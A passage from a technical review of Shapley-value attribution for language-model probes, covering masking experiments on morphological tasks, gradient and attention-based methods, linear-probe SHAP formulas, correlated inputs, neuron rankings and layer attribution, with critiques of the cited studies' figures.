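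The target unsurprisingly receives the most credit, since only 6.5% of words in the source treebanks have an ambiguous analysis for these four properties. The target has the highest value in 219 of the 247 tasks, the word before it in 16, the word after it in 11, and the second word after it in one. Adjectives and proper nouns depend on context more than common nouns and verbs do. The target receives much more of the credit in the character LSTM than in the pre-trained networks, presumably because 2,000 sentences are enough to learn common endings but not how words agree with each other.

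In the same study, Acs and colleagues also masked only the target and retrained the probe, which allows a comparison with leave-one-out. The table gives the loss as a share of the gain over the 41.0% baseline.

| Model | Accuracy with all words | Accuracy without the target | Loss as share of the gain | Target's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 90.4 | 75.8 | 30% | 58.9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 91.8 | 80.0 | 23% | 54.4% |
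| Character LSTM | 85.0 | 60.2 | 56% | 79.0% |

The shares are approximate because they come from average accuracies and the Shapley values are averages over tasks, but leave-one-out gives the target less than half of its Shapley value in XLM-RoBERTa. Much of the information in the target is also available from its neighbours, so removing it lowers accuracy only a little when they are all present and much more when they are not. The same redundancy gave layers A and B a leave-one-out score of zero in the three-layer example.

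The masking experiments by Acs and colleagues also show that the players interact, so the claim about pairs of players corrected earlier fails in their data too. Without interaction, the losses from masking different words would add up. For XLM-RoBERTa, masking the two words before the target costs 1.5 points and masking the two words after it costs 0.9, but masking all four costs 3.9. For mBERT, the losses are 2.0, 1.3 and 4.4, so in both models the words on one side can partly replace the information lost from the other. The Shapley values of the two words after the target, 10.4% and 2.9%, sum to 13.3%, far more than the roughly 2% of the gain that is lost when only those two words are masked.

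Individual tasks vary a lot around these averages. To compare two tasks, Acs and colleagues add up the absolute differences between their values over the nine positions. Half of this distance is the share of credit that would have to move to make the two tasks alike. The average distance between a task and the overall mean is 0.492, so a typical task has about a quarter of its credit in different places from the average task. Acs and colleagues also write that more than 91.5% of tasks are within 0.264 of the mean, which can't be right if the average distance is 0.492. The standard deviation of the distances is 0.264, and 91.5% is the share of tasks with a distance below 0.756, which is one standard deviation above the average.

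Grouping the tasks by grammatical property lowers the average distance from the group's mean to 0.25. Grouping by part of speech gives 0.26, and grouping by language gives 0.37. A probe for noun case in Polish therefore tends to resemble probes for case in other languages more than it resembles other Polish probes.

### Case in Hindi and Urdu

The tasks furthest from the average are about case in Hindi and Urdu, where most of the credit goes to a word after the target. Both languages use postpositions, which work like English prepositions but follow the noun. A noun takes the oblique case only when a postposition governs it. In the Hindi phrase "ghar mein" ("in the house"), "ghar" looks the same in the direct and oblique cases, but "mein" shows that it is oblique. An adjective comes before its noun, so the postposition that determines its case is usually two places to its right.

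The Shapley values for XLM-RoBERTa match this grammar. For common nouns, the next word receives 67.7% of the credit in Hindi and 64.4% in Urdu, compared with 10.4% on average over all tasks. For proper nouns and adjectives, Acs and colleagues report two conflicting sets of figures.

| Case task | Position with the most credit | Earlier passage | Later passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi proper nouns | Next word | 72–73% | 64.9% |
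| Urdu proper nouns | Next word | 72–73% | 68.5% |
| Hindi adjectives | Second word after | 59% | 82% |

The gap for Hindi adjectives is too wide to be a rounding error, so neither figure should be quoted as exact. The largest share is in the same place in both passages, and other experiments support the pattern. On average over ten runs, masking the two words after the target reduced accuracy on case tasks in the two languages by more than 20%, while masking the two words before it had almost no effect.

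In the task on Hindi proper nouns, the target word's Shapley value is −12%. Acs and colleagues conclude that the probe does better without the target. That is true on average over coalitions, but the target need not lower accuracy in every one. Overfitting may explain the negative value. No target word appears in both the training and test sentences, so a probe that links particular names to particular cases in training learns nothing useful for the test. Masking the name prevents this. The Urdu value for the same task is 3%, and each probe was trained only once, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

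Other outliers have similar explanations. In Arabic and Irish, where the verb usually comes first, the word before a noun is more informative about its case than the noun itself. In German, the preceding article is often the only sign of a noun's case. For the gender of Czech adjectives, the following word matters most, which is usually the noun the adjective describes. These examples are good evidence that the method can locate a known grammatical cue, because linguists could have predicted its position.

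### Does the left-hand advantage come from language?

The left context has a higher total value than the right in 172 of the 247 tasks. Acs and colleagues attribute this to language, arguing that nothing in the models' architecture favours one side. They also suggest that grammatical features usually spread from earlier words in a sentence to later ones.

Several results support the first part of this argument. The two pre-trained networks produce almost the same average pattern, and the distance between their patterns for a single task averages 0.206, which means they assign roughly a tenth of the credit to different positions. The character LSTM, which has a different architecture and no pre-training, also gives more credit to the words on the left. Acs and colleagues also ran simpler masking experiments, repeated ten times, and in all three models masking the two words before the target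 reduced accuracy more than masking the two words after it.

Acs and colleagues also cite networks with random weights, which show no such asymmetry. This rules out the architecture alone as its cause. But masking context words on either side changes the accuracy of these probes by less than one point, so the probes hardly use any context in which an asymmetry could appear. They also did not calculate Shapley values for the random networks. This comparison could not detect a bias that networks acquire in pre-training.

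The agreement between the three models is also not fully independent evidence, because they all processed the same sentences and any imbalance in the dataset would affect them all. For example, written sentences usually end in a punctuation mark, which takes up a position on the right but reveals little about morphology. If the targets tend to come late in their sentences, the left-hand players also contain more words. Matching the number of words on each side would test both possibilities.

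The character LSTM relies three times as much on the left context as on the right, perhaps partly because of where its classifier reads the output. In 82% of tasks, this is at the target word's last character. At that position, the forward pass has read the left context and the whole word, while the backward pass has read the right context and only one character of the word. The model can therefore combine the left context with the word more easily.

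Masking adds another uncertainty. Half of the coalitions hide the target, and many hide most of the sentence, whereas BERT's pre-training masked only 15% of tokens. If the frozen network handles masks worse on one side than on the other, the Shapley values will reflect that as well as where the information is. In a later talk, *Indirect Probing Experiments* (2024), study co-author Hamerlik listed both the networks' handling of masks and the cause of the left-hand advantage as open questions.

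The reliability of the count of 172 depends on how many independent observations it contains. Acs and colleagues report a *p*-value of 6.26 × 10<sup>−5</sup> from a sign test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least this lopsided. For 172 out of 247, a two-sided test gives about 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. But both figures assume 247 independent tasks. Russian alone supplies 13 of them, the Slavic languages supply 79, and tasks in the same language draw on the same treebanks. Indo-European languages account for 212 tasks, and the other 35 cover only seven languages. Each coalition was also run only once, so chance may have decided which side came out ahead in the tasks where the two are close. A test that treats each language family as one observation would be much more conservative.

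The advantage also varies across language families. Ács and colleagues state that masking the two preceding words lowers probe accuracy more than masking the two following words in all the large families. But Ács notes in her slides that the opposite holds for case tasks in the Baltic and Indic languages.

Even if the left-hand advantage is a fact about these languages, it does not show that features spread forwards. In German, for example, a noun's gender determines the form of the article before it. When a probe uses the article to predict the noun's gender, the left context is credited, although the grammatical influence runs from right to left. Acs and colleagues define the target without regard to which word controls the other, so their values can show where a cue is but not the direction of control. The results support the narrower conclusion that, in this mostly Indo-European sample,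 the words before the target carry somewhat more recoverable information about it than the words after it.

Defining the players by grammatical relation would make the analysis more relevant to questions about agreement. Hamerlik did something similar by masking words according to their role in the sentence. Masking the target together with its subject lowered accuracy by 10.46% compared with masking the target alone, and by 15% when the target was a verb. Masking an adjective along with the target lowered accuracy by about 6%, and masking a determiner, such as an article, lowered it by about 5%. A Shapley calculation with the subject, object and modifiers as players could divide the credit among them regardless of their position in the sentence.

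### Gradients and Value Zeroing

Running 512 coalitions is feasible for nine positions but not for every word in a long text. Gradient attribution needs only one pass forwards and one backwards through the probe. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained a probe on each layer of BERT to predict properties of whole sentences, with 100,000 training and 10,000 test examples per task. The probe's input was the average $\bar h$ of the sentence's token vectors $h_i$. They scored each token by

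$$s_i=\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \bar h}\cdot h_i$$

where $y_c$ is the probability of the correct label. The gradient shows in which direction the average would have to move to raise that probability, and the score measures how far the token's vector points that way.

For a probe with a linear output $w\cdot\bar h+b$, the gradient score is exactly *n* times the Shapley value if removing a token replaces its vector with zero and the number of tokens in the average stays at *n*. Each token then adds $w\cdot h_i/n$ to the output of every coalition it joins, so that is its Shapley value, while its gradient score is $w\cdot h_i$. A probability is not linear in the probe's input, so the relation holds only approximately for the scores of Mohebbi and colleagues. Their payoff is the probability on one example, whereas Acs and colleagues use accuracy over a test set.

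A more important difference is that Mohebbi and colleagues give credit to vectors inside the network, which already contain information from other words. In one task, the probe estimates the number of words in a sentence. Its accuracy falls from 91% at the first layer to 44% at the last, and in the upper layers most of the credit goes to the full stop and to a separator token that BERT adds at the end. The word count doesn't originate in the full stop, but the full stop's vector keeps positional information after the vectors of other common tokens have largely lost it. Masking words at the input would instead show which words supplied the information.

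When the information a task needs comes from a particular word or ending, the two questions can have the same answer. For the number of a sentence's object, articles such as "a" and the ending "s", when BERT's tokenizer splits it off, score highest. For tense, the endings "ed" and "s" score highest. After the first few layers, the vectors for the plural "s" and the verbal "s" form separate clusters, although the tokenizer treats them as the same token. When Mohebbi and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words, the scores of those words rose sharply. The rank correlation between a token's score and whether it had been swapped grew over the first few layers.

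Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), measures how much one token's vector depends on another's within a single layer. In an attention head, each token has a query and a key, which determine how strongly tokens attend to each other, and a value, which is the content passed on. To measure the effect of token *j* on token *i*, the method sets *j*'s value to zero in every head and recalculates *i*'s vector. It leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so attention to the other tokens stays the same. The score is the cosine distance between the new vector and the original.

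*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tests Value Zeroing on sentences where one cue word determines the correct form of another word. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". With the verb masked, BERT chose the right form in 96% of the examples, so it must have used the cue. Across all layers, Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other measures of mixing between tokens did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

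Value Zeroing scores correlate strongly with probe accuracy across layers, with probes doing better at layers where the network makes more use of the relevant words. But the method does not divide a probe's accuracy among the input tokens. It uses neither a probe nor labels, and a large cosine distance may reflect a change unrelated to the property of interest. It also removes one token at a time, so it can understate the importance of two words that supply the same cue. Unlike masking input words, it shows the layer at which their information arrives.

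### Attention weights and attention flow

Attention weights take the least extra computation to use for token attribution, because the network already calculates them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that they are not Shapley values. Suppose each token's Shapley value were the total attention it receives. By efficiency, the payoff would then have to be the total attention among the tokens present. But the weights from each attending token always sum to 1, so it adds exactly 1 to every coalition it joins. All these tokens would therefore have the same Shapley value, whereas in practice some receive more attention than others.

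The proof works for this payoff, with the remaining weights rescaled to sum to 1 whenever a token is missing. But the proposition that no game has unequal attention weights as its Shapley values is too strong. Any list of numbers is the set of Shapley values for the game in which each player adds its own number to whatever coalition it joins. Still, nothing connects raw attention weights to a payoff one might care about, such as a probe's accuracy.

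Their proof for leave-one-out doesn't account for the exception described earlier, a player that adds the same amount to every coalition. They write the Shapley value as the leave-one-out value divided by *n*, plus a remainder from the smaller coalitions, and conclude that the two values differ whenever the remainder isn't zero. For such a player, the remainder is exactly (*n* − 1)/*n* of the leave-one-out value, so the two values are equal.

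Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove a positive result about attention flow. This method treats the network as pipes between the tokens of successive layers, with attention weights as the pipes' capacities, and calculates the largest flow that can pass through. If the players are the tokens of one layer and a coalition's payoff is the flow that passes through its members, then each token's outflow is its Shapley value.

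The proof that attention flows are Shapley values depends on calculating the flow only once, for the whole network. Blocking a token then removes only that token's outflow, so the players (the tokens) do not interact, and leave-one-out would give the same values. Recalculating the flow after each removal could reroute it, and the proof would no longer apply. The players must also belong to one layer, since blocking a token in an earlier layer would change the flow in later ones. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow does not measure whether a prediction is correct. Attention flow therefore satisfies the Shapley axioms when the payoff is total flow, but this gives no reason to expect its values to match the Shapley values for a probe's accuracy.

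### Models that read from left to right

mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa let every token draw on both sides of its context. Most current text-generating models let a token's vector depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a probe reads the target's vector in such a model, masking later words can't change the vector, so every player on the right is null and has a Shapley value of zero. The left context would then get all the credit that the target doesn't, purely because of the architecture. To compare the two sides, a researcher would have to read a vector at the end of the sentence, where information from all the words can arrive, and the result would also depend on what the network carries forward to that point.

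Work on newer models has also used other payoffs. Mohammadi's study of flight choices attributes a recent model's answer to the words of its prompt, without a probe. The players can also be model components instead of words. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva compute Shapley values for the attention heads of BERT and RoBERTa.

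## Attributing a probe's result to neurons and learned features

Masking a word changes the vector that a probe receives. A researcher can also keep that vector and divide the probe's result among its entries. The players are then the probe's inputs, such as hidden dimensions, neuron outputs, SAE features or statistics about attention heads. If the probe is linear, a short formula gives the Shapley values, so no coalitions need to be evaluated.

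### The formula for a linear probe

A linear probe that separates two labels multiplies each input $h_j$ by a weight $w_j$, sums the products and adds a constant *b*. The result, called the logit, is the log-odds of the first label. Let the payoff be the logit on one example, with interventional removal, so that values from a background dataset replace the missing inputs. If $\mu_j$ is the mean of input *j* in that dataset, the expected logit is

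$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jh_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\mu_j$$

When input *j* joins a coalition, its term changes from $w_j\mu_j$ to $w_jh_j$ and every other term stays the same. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same for all coalitions, and so is the average:

$$\phi_j=w_j(h_j-\mu_j)$$

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula. It holds even when the inputs are correlated, because the mean of a sum depends only on the mean of each term. Leave-one-out gives the same values because no input interacts with another. In the earlier example of a probe with weights 1 and 2, the formula gives the ±3 and ±2 in the first row of the table.

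Studies often rank inputs by the average magnitude of their SHAP values. For a linear probe, this average is the size of the input's weight times the input's average distance from its mean. If a researcher rescales all the inputs to have the same average distance before training, the SHAP ranking matches the ranking by weight size.

A probe for more than two labels has one logit per label, and the Shapley values for a single logit are partly arbitrary. Adding the same multiple of $h_j$ to every logit leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, but it changes the value of input *j* for each logit. The added term cancels in the difference between two labels' logits, so the values for that difference don't change.

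The formula ignores the correct label, so it describes the probe's output rather than its performance. Using the average margin as the payoff brings in the label and keeps the formula simple. The margin is the logit when the first label is correct and minus the logit when the second is. If the two labels are equally common and the same dataset serves as the background, the value of input *j* is $w_j$ times half the difference between its means for the two labels (first minus second). In the earlier example, the informative dimension gets 3 and the noisy one gets 0. These values are not shares of accuracy, because the margin keeps growing as the probe becomes more confident in a correct answer, while accuracy stays the same.

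### Why gradient methods agree with SHAP on a linear probe

Integrated Gradients is an attribution method that moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $h'$ to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(h_j-h'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\big(h'+\alpha(h-h')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Gradient times input takes less compute because it evaluates the gradient only at the actual input, then multiplies it by $h_j-h'_j$. The gradient of a linear probe is $w_j$ everywhere, so with the background mean as the baseline, both methods give $w_j(h_j-\mu_j)$, which is the SHAP value. Agreement between the three methods on a linear probe therefore helps check the code but is not evidence that the attribution is right. Xie and Al-Moubayed call the methods "analytically identical" in this case, so they added a probe with a hidden layer to compare them.

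The methods differ on a nonlinear probe because they take different routes from the baseline to the input. With a single baseline, the Shapley value switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones, and averages the results over all possible orders. Integrated Gradients changes all the inputs together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies Integrated Gradients with the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that vary continuously. If the function is linear, an input gets the same credit on every route.

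Suppose a neuron in a probe's hidden layer outputs $\max(0,\,2h_1+h_2-2)$. When both inputs go from their baseline of 0 to their actual value of 1, the output rises from 0 to 1.

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3 |

Neither input alone can switch the neuron on, so the Shapley value splits the output equally between them. On the straight line, the neuron switches on two thirds of the way along, and from there the output rises twice as fast with input 1 as with input 2. Gradient times input applies this final slope to the whole distance, so its attributions sum to three times the actual output.

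Attributions also depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a function that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each input one half. With (1, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because only the second differs from its baseline value. A comparison of methods should therefore use the same baseline for each.

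The simple formula fails even for a linear probe if the payoff is a probability. Suppose two inputs each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. The first to join raises the probability from 50% to 88.1%, and the second raises it to 98.2%. The Shapley value of each is the average of the two increases, 24.1 percentage points. Gradient times input gives each only 3.5 points, because the probability curve is almost flat at a logit of 4. Calculating exact Shapley values for probabilities can also be very hard with many inputs, as a later section explains.

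When the payoff is accuracy, gradients can't be used for attribution, because a tiny change to an input usually leaves every prediction the same and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The researcher has to remove inputs and count the predictions that change.

### Correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, conditional removal can credit an input that the probe ignores. To see how much, suppose a probe reads two inputs but outputs only the first, $g(h)=h_1$. The inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 on the example being explained.

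With interventional removal, the linear formula gives input 1 a value of 1 and input 2 a value of 0. With conditional removal, the expected value of input 1 is 0.8 when only input 2 is present.

| Order of joining | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, input 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Input 2, input 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.6** | **0.4** |

Input 2 has zero weight but gets 40% of the credit. Chen and colleagues point out that this violates an axiom proposed by Sundararajan and Najmi, under which any input that the model's function does not depend on gets zero credit. It doesn't violate the null player axiom, because input 2 changes the payoff when it joins the empty coalition.

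Conditional values can also be hard to interpret for single examples. If input 1 were 0 and input 2 were still 1, the probe's output would be 0, which is its average. Interventional removal would give both inputs a value of 0, while conditional removal would give −0.4 to input 1 and 0.4 to input 2.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) repeats the usual objection to interventional removal, that it tests the model on combinations of inputs outside its training data. In the example, interventional removal keeps input 1 at 1 but gives input 2 a value below −1 about 16% of the time, compared with about 0.1% in real data where input 1 is 1. The objection matters little for a linear probe's logit, since the average logit depends only on the inputs' means. It matters much more for a probe with a hidden layer, whose output on such combinations may be arbitrary.

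Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. Their example for interventional removal is a bank whose customers want to know why its model rejected them. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending platform LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their means one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. Setting a feature to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly its interventional value, so this result follows largely from the formula and illustrates what interventional values mean without independently testing them.

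To argue for conditional removal, they use the example of a biologist who wants to find the genes behind a drug response rather than explain a particular model. They simulated a drug response by adding noise to the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000 measured in leukaemia patients. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on absolute weights, which tends to pick a few inputs from a correlated group. When they ranked the genes by the average magnitude of their Shapley values, conditional values recovered more of the 40 than interventional values did. The conditional values gave credit to relevant genes even where the lasso had picked correlated genes instead.

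Researchers can also spread the credit by changing the model. When Chen and colleagues added a penalty on squared weights, interventional values recovered more of the true genes than they had with the lasso, and about as many as the conditional values had. Fitting this model took seconds, whereas estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. The conditional calculation also assumed normally distributed features, which would be a poor assumption for SAE features that are zero on most inputs. Researchers using probes to find where information lies could therefore start with a penalty on squared weights.

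Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional removal to detect models that depend indirectly on a sensitive feature the developers excluded. Using health survey data from 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional removal still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with the other inputs.

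For a probe, neither pair of values shows whether the network uses input 1 or input 2. Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by rewriting the inputs as independent factors, for which the two rules agree. But there are many ways to do this. In the example, replacing input 2 with the part of it that input 1 doesn't predict would give all the credit to input 1. Replacing input 1 with the part of it that input 2 doesn't predict would instead give input 2 a value of 0.8. The removal rules agree within each version because its players are uncorrelated, but the two versions have different players.

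### Attention-head statistics

*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod et al., 2026) applies SHAP to a probe that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. The probe is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, and its inputs are one number per attention head, measuring how widely the head spreads its attention. If $p_i$ is the weight a head gives to token *i*, this number is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, averaged over the tokens. It is 0 when all attention goes to one token and close to 1 when attention is spread over many. The models had between 448 and 4,096 heads. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.867, about the same as a probe on the final layer's hidden states.

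Ostmeier and colleagues say they use SHAP to attribute "predictive performance" to heads, but the payoff in their formula is the classifier's output. A head with a large SHAP value therefore doesn't necessarily improve the predictions.

They conclude that middle layers carry the most signal, based on the average depth of the layers with above-average SHAP values. On a scale from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top, this average was 0.46 to 0.57 for three Qwen3 models and 0.33 to 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the average would also be about 0.5 if the selected layers were spread evenly through the network, or were a mixture of very early and very late ones. Showing a concentration in the middle would require the full distribution over layers.

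They also trained probes on the last layer alone and then added earlier layers five at a time. Performance rose with the first few additions and levelled off well before the probe included every layer. This shows that the last layer is not enough, but it can't show that the middle layers are best, because adding layers from last to first favours the later ones. If an early layer and a late layer carry the same information, the early one appears to add nothing.

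The rankings of heads may also be specific to one dataset. When Ostmeier and colleagues tested the probe on a dataset it was not trained on, it did no better than a plain, untrained average over all heads. The probe's learned weights therefore gave no advantage on the new dataset, and a linear probe's SHAP values are calculated from those weights. Before interpreting a head as important for correctness in general, one should check that it ranks highly in probes trained on several datasets.

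### Features of a "latent debate"

In *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025), the players are 15 statistics about a model's hidden states as it judges whether a claim is true. The method projects the states of the last few prompt tokens onto the model's vocabulary and measures how far each leans towards "True" or "False". It treats these leanings as arguments that support or attack one another, and combines them into final strengths. The 15 statistics are the number of attacks and the mean and variance of the initial and final strengths, calculated separately for the lower, middle and upper thirds of the network.

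Chen, Yin and Toni trained a classifier made of decision trees on these statistics to detect false answers. They used SHAP's algorithm for trees, with interventional removal and the predicted probability as the payoff. The variance of the initial strengths in the middle third had the highest importance. They interpret this as evidence that disagreement in the middle layers is associated with false answers. A simpler test partly supports this interpretation. When they used individual statistics as detectors, the variance of the initial strengths had the highest average AUROC, 0.77, compared with 0.82 for the full classifier.

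The exact division of credit is less certain, because the statistics depend on each other by construction. The initial strengths lie between −1 and 1, so their variance can't exceed 1 minus the square of their mean. If the mean is 0.9, the variance is at most 0.19, but interventional removal can combine that mean with a variance of 0.6. The final strengths and the number of attacks also come from the initial strengths, so the trees could have relied on one statistic when another would have worked nearly as well.

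The result also depends on how the method reads the hidden states. When Chen, Yin and Toni replaced the vocabulary projection with one trained to match the model's final predictions, the detector's average AUROC on three datasets fell from 0.87 to 0.67. The SHAP values rank the statistics the researchers chose to calculate, and calculating them differently could change the ranking.

### ConceptSHAP

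ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), divides a measure of performance instead of a classifier's output. Its players are concepts, each represented by a direction in a layer's activations. The method measures how strongly each activation points in these directions and keeps only those scores. A small trained network then converts the scores back into activations, which the rest of the original network uses to make a prediction.

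The payoff, called completeness, compares the accuracy of this prediction with that of the original network. If $A_S$ is the best accuracy from the concepts in *S*, $A_f$ is the original network's accuracy and $A_0$ is chance, then

$$\eta(S)=\frac{A_S-A_0}{A_f-A_0}$$

Suppose the original network is 90% accurate, chance is 50%, and predictions from a set of concepts are 80% accurate. Completeness is then 0.75, and by the efficiency property the concepts' Shapley values add up to 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the share of the network's accuracy above chance that the concepts can't reproduce. SHAP values for a classifier's output have no such remainder, so they can't show that the researcher left out an important feature.

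The definition allows the best small network for each coalition, so ConceptSHAP resembles attribution with retrained probes and raises the same concern about powerful probes. A flexible enough small network could compute the label from the concept scores and then produce whatever activations lead to that label. High completeness would then show that the concepts contain enough information to solve the task, but not that the original network uses them to solve it.

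### When the information is spread across many neurons

If many neurons carry the same information, there may be no meaningful way to rank them. Suppose 64 neurons each carry the correct label as +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. A probe on any one neuron is right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy rises to 84% with any four neurons, 98% with any sixteen, and almost 100% with all 64.

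With retrained probes, symmetry gives every neuron the same Shapley value, about 0.8 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 200 test sentences. Any ranking estimated from such data reflects sampling noise, and different neurons would rank highest in another sample. Leave-one-out would be no better, because removing one of the 64 neurons barely changes accuracy.

A probe can hide this problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2022), Antverg and Belinkov criticised the then-common practice of using the same probe to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking. If the top 50 neurons gave high accuracy, the ranking might be good, or the probe might do well even with a poor ranking. They separated these two explanations by testing rankings from one method with probes from another. They also introduced a ranking that needs no probe and scores neurons by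 how much their average activation differs between labels. Their other objection was that a neuron can carry information that the model doesn't use.

In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tested a similar ranking against random choice. They wanted to predict from the last token of the prompt whether the model's answer would be false. They compared each feed-forward neuron's average contribution before false answers with its average before true ones. They then trained linear probes on several sets of neurons, each with as many neurons as the model has hidden dimensions. The table gives the AUROC of these probes on held-out data.

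| Neurons | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random (average of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The random neurons did slightly better than the selected ones in all three models. The ranking still contains some information, since the lowest-ranked neurons performed close to chance, but it didn't help in choosing a large set. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many highly ranked neurons in the later layers carry overlapping information. A method that scores each neuron separately can't detect this overlap, whereas Shapley values would discount some of it.

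Selecting neurons did help with small sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons with random sets that had the same number of neurons from each layer. On the question-answering dataset TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size and in every model, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they had an advantage in sets of up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, but none for Qwen. This pattern fits the 64-neuron example if some neurons are less noisy than others, because choosing the less noisy ones helps in a small set, while a large set averages out the noise however its neurons are chosen.

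*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that selected neurons did much better than random ones in similarly small sets. It used logistic regression with a penalty on absolute weights to select 0.035% of the neurons in Mistral-7B, roughly 160. A classifier using them detected false answers on TriviaQA with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the same number of random neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method selected only 0.002% of the neurons. A classifier using these beat one using random neurons on three datasets but did worse on questions about things that don't exist (43.1% compared with 50.6%).

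A set of neurons that beats random neurons is useful, but other sets may be useful too. The penalty that Gao and colleagues used tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group and drop the others, so a slightly different training sample might have produced another set with the same accuracy. One could test this by repeating the selection on resampled data, or by excluding the selected neurons and measuring the accuracy of a second set chosen from the rest. If the second set is nearly as good, the ranks of individual neurons mean little, and it would be better to treat groups of correlated neurons as single players.

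## Attributing probe accuracy to layers and attention heads

The largest natural groups of neurons in a transformer are its layers and attention heads. A researcher can remove a layer either from the probe's input or from the network itself, and the two choices can produce opposite rankings of the same layers.

### Layer outputs as the probe's inputs

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the vectors it receives, so its output still contains much of what earlier layers produced. Layer outputs are therefore redundant players in the Shapley game, regardless of what the network has learned.

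Suppose single-layer probes on a four-layer network score 20, 30, 36 and 40 points above chance, and each layer keeps everything a probe could read from the layers below. A probe on several layers then scores the same as a probe on the highest of them.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer probing | 20 | 30 | 36 | 40 | 126 |
| Gain when adding layers from first to last | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
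| Gain when adding layers from last to first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 5.0 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 15.3 | 40 |

Every layer can supply the first 20 points, so all four share them equally. Layers 2 to 4 share the next 10 points, layers 3 and 4 share the next 6, and layer 4 gets the last 4 to itself. If $a_k$ is the score of layer *k* alone and $a_0=0$, the value of layer *l* in a network of *n* such layers is

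$$\phi_l=\sum_{k=1}^{l}\frac{a_k-a_{k-1}}{n-k+1}$$

The values can only rise with depth under these assumptions. Layer 4 gets three times as much credit as layer 1, although layer 1 made 20 points' worth of information readable and layer 4 added only 4 points. The values measure how useful each layer's output is to a probe, so they don't show how much information each layer made readable.

A more powerful probe could reverse this ranking. The network calculates each layer's vectors from those of the layer below, so no layer as a whole can hold information about the text that the layer below lacks. An ideal probe that reads every token's vector would therefore do as well with the earliest layer in a coalition as with the whole coalition. The earliest layers would then get the most credit, or all layers would get equal credit if the network lost no information. Later layers score higher with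 simple probes because they put the information in a form that is easier to read, or because the probe reads a single token and attention has brought information to it from other tokens.

For some properties, simple probes are also more accurate on the early layers. In the sentence-length task of Mohebbi and colleagues, accuracy fell steeply from the first layer to the last, so the early layers would probably get most of the credit.

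No published study seems to have used Shapley values to divide a probe's accuracy among layer outputs. Ostmeier and colleagues came close by starting with the last layer and adding earlier ones five at a time, but they used only one order, while Shapley values average over all orders. In the example above, their order gives all the credit to layer 4.

The full Shapley calculation is feasible for a single task. mBERT's embedding layer and 12 further layers form 8,192 coalitions, 16 times as many as the 512 that Acs and colleagues ran for each task. Their probe would also suit this calculation because it reads a weighted sum of the layers. Each layer adds only one weight, so the probe has hardly more parameters for memorising with a large coalition than with a small one. By contrast, a probe that concatenates the 13 layer vectors would have 9,984 inputs for the full coalition and 768 for a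 single layer.

### What learned layer weights measure

Most studies that compare layers use methods that take less computation than Shapley values. They either train a separate probe on each layer or train one probe on a weighted sum of layers and report the learned weights. Single-layer probing shows where a property is easiest to read, but in the example its scores add up to more than three times the available accuracy.

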